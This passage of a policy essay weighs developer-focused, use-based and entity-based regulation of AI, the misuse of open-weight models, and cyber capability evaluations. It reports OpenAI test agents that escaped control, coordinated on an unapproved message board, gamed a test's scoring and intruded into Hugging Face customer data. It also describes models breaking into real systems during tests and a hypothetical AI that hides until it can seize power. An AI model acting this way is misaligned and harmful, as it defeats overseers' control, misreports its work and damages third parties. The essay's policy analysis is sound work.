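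Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, puts the number of agents using the board at about 1,200. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI realized that its own test was responsible. By then the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

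A law that covers only deployers is hard to apply to this case because OpenAI hadn't put the unreleased model into a product, so there was no customer to investigate or application to classify. Defenders of use-based law could answer that running hacking agents is a use and that OpenAI was the deployer. That reading is reasonable, but it makes testing a model a regulated activity, and testing is part of development, which Perault wants to leave alone.

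Criminal law also fits poorly, because the main federal law on computer intrusion generally requires someone to have intended the unauthorized access, and it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI did. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state doing the same thing deliberately would probably have committed a crime.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless sued OpenAI under existing civil law on November 16. He used the Unfair Competition Law and the state's rules on public nuisance, which concern interference with rights that a whole community shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards, used a test environment with exploitable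 flaws, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public by promising strict controls. The state has to prove these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The suit supports Perault's view that old laws can reach new conduct. In this case they may reach further than a recent law written for AI developers. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but KQED found that the requirement covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. A law aimed at developers, like one aimed at uses, can therefore miss a harm if its drafters define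 the harm too narrowly.

But the suit came four months after the break-in, and the state had no routine way under general law to learn about earlier failures. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The civil penalties may also be too small to matter. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so 80 violations would cost OpenAI $400,000, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The court's power to make OpenAI change how it tests models and surrender profits is probably more important.

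### Dividing the duties

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that rules for models and rules for uses could both miss the most distinctive dangers of advanced AI. It recommended entity-based regulation of large developers, much as the United States supervises banks and insurers. The Hugging Face incident fits this argument. If California's allegations are true, the fault lay in how OpenAI ran and monitored its tests, and neither a safer model release nor a more careful customer would have corrected it.

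Others argue for regulating the model itself. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", because nobody can list all the applications of a system like ChatGPT (openparliament.ca). Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* proposes a central regulator that acts before deployment, partly because agencies that each supervise one industry could miss a system that evades human control. But a regulator that examined only finished models would be too late to prevent an accident during testing. An article in Fortune (2026) objects that approval before release comes too early, because no examiner can predict what a system will do with tools that don't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use.

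These arguments are easier to reconcile if each company answers for what it controls. A developer controls its test environment and knows, or can find out, where its model fails, so the law can require it to contain dangerous tests, report escapes and warn the companies that build on its model. A deployer knows the purpose and the customers, so it can check whether the model suits the job and watch for misuse. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports regulating uses and their effects, and advises lawmakers to use technical thresholds sparingly. But it finds that generative AI's supply chain departs from the assumptions behind existing rules, which makes accountability harder to assign. Lawmakers can therefore support use-based law without putting all the responsibility on the last company in the chain.

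The usual reply is that duties for developers would hurt small and open ones most. Willison (2024) quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, who argued that if creators of general-purpose models were liable for harmful uses, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build them. This is a strong argument against liability for whatever strangers do with a model, but a much weaker one against a duty to keep one's own hacking agents off other people's computers, which would be little burden for a university group that never tests such agents. Reporting duties and legal reviews do burden small developers more, but lawmakers can limit them to large companies, as SB 53 does with some of its requirements. A developer that publishes its weights can't monitor every user, but it can document known faults when it releases the model.

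Use-based law also burdens small companies. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* presents the argument that rules based on use often cover far more activity than rules based on models, though they may sound friendlier to the market. Training thresholds affect only a few companies, while any startup can build a hiring tool on someone else's model. If the developer has no duty to explain how it tested the model and where the model fails, the startup has to find out for itself.

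## Misuse of capable open models

Lawmakers can make a commercial voice-cloning service ask for proof of consent, and a criminal who uses the service leaves records with the company. If he instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own computer, he deals with no company and is both the deployer and the user. Lawmakers can give him the same duties as other deployers, such as keeping records and watching for misuse, but he is planning a crime and will ignore them.

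Another objection to Jeffries's proposal, besides the missing deployer, is that anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well these resist clever prompts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer also can't monitor users or recall the model. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open models with the safeguards deliberately removed. Use-based law can then deter misuse only through the threat of punishment, and the police can act only after the harm, if they find the criminal.

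### When punishment fails to deter

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when the prospect of paying for harm makes people careful enough, and when the state should set safety rules beforehand. He was writing about accidents and civil suits, but much of his reasoning also applies to fines for crimes. The prospect of paying has little effect on people who can't pay for all the harm they might do, or who will probably never be sued. But people who run a risk often know more about it than a regulator does, and liability is cheaper to administer because courts get involved only after someone is hurt.

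Suppose a hacker can use a downloaded model to cause $500 million of damage. He owns $1 million, and the police have a 5% chance of catching him. A court can take no more than he has, so his expected penalty is 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000, or one ten-thousandth of the harm. If he expects to earn $200,000 from the attack, his expected profit after the penalty is $150,000. To make the expected penalty equal the harm, the court would have to collect $10 billion. Better policing wouldn't make them equal either, because even a 50% chance of catching him would raise the expected penalty to only $500,000.

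The threat of prison helps because a court can imprison someone who has no money. It would cancel this hacker's expected profit only if he dreaded prison as much as losing $3 million, as many people probably do. But the threat is weak for a hacker whose country won't extradite him, and weaker still for one who works for a foreign government.

Punishing users is a reasonable response to small crimes, such as the $5,000 voice-cloning fraud that worried Jeffries, but a poor response to an attack on a power grid. At the same 5% chance of punishment, a $100,000 penalty for the fraud has an expected value of $5,000, which equals the harm, and a criminal with $1 million can pay it.

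None of this proves that governments should restrict open models. Courts could instead hold a large developer liable for a careless release, as SB 1047 would have allowed, because such a developer is easy to find and may be able to pay $500 million. Jeffries fears that developers would then publish nothing, which is a reason to find out first how much harm open models add.

### How much danger an open model adds

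Supporters of open release often reply that the marginal risk is small, because criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and older models. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, OpenAI tested for marginal risk in 2025 by fine-tuning its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to perform malicious tasks, found it no more dangerous than models already available, and released it. They object that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no single developer has to justify. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

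How far open models lag behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how long society has to prepare. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers that comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

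Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the British and American institutes, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path to the goal. Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. In 41 tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary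 code, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average.

Skill at writing exploits was also why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack.

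Four months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Baptista and Chen compare Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 with those of the later Claude Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) and well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). Anthropic found a smaller gap in its own tests, where GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks and completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical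 set.

The US government estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind closed models, while Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag at six or seven months. In December 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had hardened and in which it had planted no attack path. If the lag stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability by the summer of 2027.

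"Small marginal risk" describes GLM-5.3 poorly, though it was a defensible description of gpt-oss in 2025. The right comparison is with the models criminals could already download, and Z.ai says GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation tests.

There is much less evidence of actual crime. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LAMEHUG, malware that it linked to Russian military hackers. The malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and got back commands for collecting files and information from infected computers. A competent programmer could have written those commands in minutes, so the model added little. The hackers also reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so a company could have cut them off. James Strahler used many models to make his abusive images, but it isn't clear how many of those models he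 had downloaded. In *Locked Down*, a policy essay from August 2026, Leicht acknowledges that the visible dangers so far have come from closed models inside the leading labs, and calls this temporary. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a developer has no log of what someone does with a model at home.

### Defenders and closed models

The companies that favor open release also say that defenders need it. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 24, 2026) argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses first. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by early August, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

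GLM-5.3's scores offer some support, since the model is relatively better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A defender who finds a flaw can start repairing it, while an attacker still has to build a working exploit. Open models also suit a hospital or bank that can't send its code to an outside company. The security firm Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

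But defenders with access to the best closed models are already ahead of anyone using an open one. AISI therefore treats open models' lag as time to prepare, and publishing a stronger open model shortens it. Open models most help the defenders left out of programs such as Project Glasswing, who are often the slowest to install patches. The argument that open models help defenders is weaker still in biology, because a laboratory can't send everyone a patch against a new disease.

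Another reply is that closed models are no safer. The signatories of the letter point out that thieves can steal them, criminals can misuse them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. There is evidence for each. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations. In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that the company believed were cut off from the internet, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes. Graphistry also suspects that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of two closed American models. This technique, called distillation, copies much of what a model can do without anyone stealing its weights.

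These cases show that keeping a model closed is not enough to prevent misuse. Closed release still has an advantage over open release, because Anthropic could see the espionage campaign on its own servers and close the accounts. But developers of closed models need duties too, including a duty to guard their weights.

### Harms that give warning

Jeffries trusts public use to reveal problems that developers can't foresee. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a useful way to decide where that trust is reasonable. He separates dangers that will probably produce a "foreshock", a smaller disaster that makes governments act, from dangers that may not.

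He thinks hacking will give warning before it causes a catastrophe. Criminals will use open models to break into companies and do billions of dollars of damage, and he expects governments to step in long before the internet collapses. He thinks bioterrorism will probably give warning too. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks he looked at is zero. In his view, AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and an anthrax mailing that kills two people with AI's help would be enough to cause a political panic. An AI system that plans to seize power is different, he argues, because it has every reason to hide until it can win.

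Alexander is neutral on open models and expects them to be unsustainable in the long run. He advises people worried about AI not to use their limited political influence to push for a ban that a foreshock, a smaller disaster preceding a larger one, would bring about anyway. He also doubts that open models add much to the danger of an AI takeover, because any such problem should appear in closed models about six months earlier. A legislature has different constraints, so a reader can accept all this and still want it to act sooner.

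The best counterargument, which Alexander raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold and thousandfold stages. Going from two to a thousand takes about nine doublings, which leaves four and a half years for a warning to arrive if each doubling takes six months, or a year and a half if each takes two. Nobody knows the real rate. GLM-5.3's exploitation scores were more than double those of a model released two months earlier, though a hacking test doesn't measure deaths. He replies to the counterargument that AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone will alarm people enough.

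A government that bans open releases after an attack can stop later models, but it also can't recall the one used in the attack from everyone who has downloaded it. If investigators need a year to establish that AI helped, the stronger models released in that year will be in circulation too.

Learning from public use can address fraud, abusive images and most hacking, as long as the lessons lead to better defenses and more cautious later releases. For biological weapons, Jeffries's approach works only if an early attack is small and recognizable. It can't address an AI system that hides what it can do. That danger requires testing the model before release and inspecting the company that trains it.

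Testing can reveal things about a model that its developer didn't expect. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it increased the later stages of training. The company noticed this before publishing the weights, so it didn't have to learn it from a crime.

### A model published abroad

GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all come from China, which is the hardest problem for anyone who wants to restrict open models by national law. The main proposals each address it differently.

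Petropoulos and colleagues want common standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models. A developer might have to add safeguards before release, or give the weights only to verified users. An American rule of this kind would bind OpenAI and Meta, but it would limit what criminals can do only if the most capable open model would otherwise be American, and in late 2026 the leading ones are Chinese. Leicht expects the American government to tighten procurement rules and press the cloud companies that host foreign models. Those measures would keep Chinese models out of many ordinary businesses, but a criminal could still download the same file from a server elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers that put models on the European market, but fining a developer doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Release rules would have little effect without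 an agreement that includes China. Z.ai's voluntary two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees a reason for caution, though it gives defenders very little time.

Entity-based regulation has a different strength, which is that it lets regulators look at the company as a whole. The Carnegie paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. Regulators could then examine how the company guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on spending to one based on computing power because developers keep finding ways to improve models without a larger initial training run. Z.ai, for example, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got every improvement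 from later training.

But a spending threshold does nothing about a small group that fine-tunes somebody else's weights, or about a foreign company outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit this, writing that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the most advanced ones, "we do not have any very good answer". They say strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt these would work without close cooperation between governments. They do support heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure.

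The July 2026 letter doesn't propose a way to stop a foreign release. Its signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose prohibition and want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is close to Jeffries's demand for proof. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More American open models might reduce dependence on Chinese ones and would give defenders more choice, but hackers could still use GLM-5.3. The signatories may not all hold this view firmly. OpenAI signed the letter, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned on August 17 about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Anthropic did not sign, and according to Alexander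 it said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities".

Jeffries's approach covers a foreign model only when someone uses it where the law applies. It can still help prevent misuse if lawmakers regulate the things an attacker needs as well as the attacker. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger security standards for energy grids and other critical infrastructure. A DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer got help from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. Jeffries hasn't proposed such rules, but they fit his principle of regulating dangerous activities rather than models, and they don't depend on finding the attacker or on China's consent. However, they cost money every year and protect only against attacks that someone thought to prepare for.
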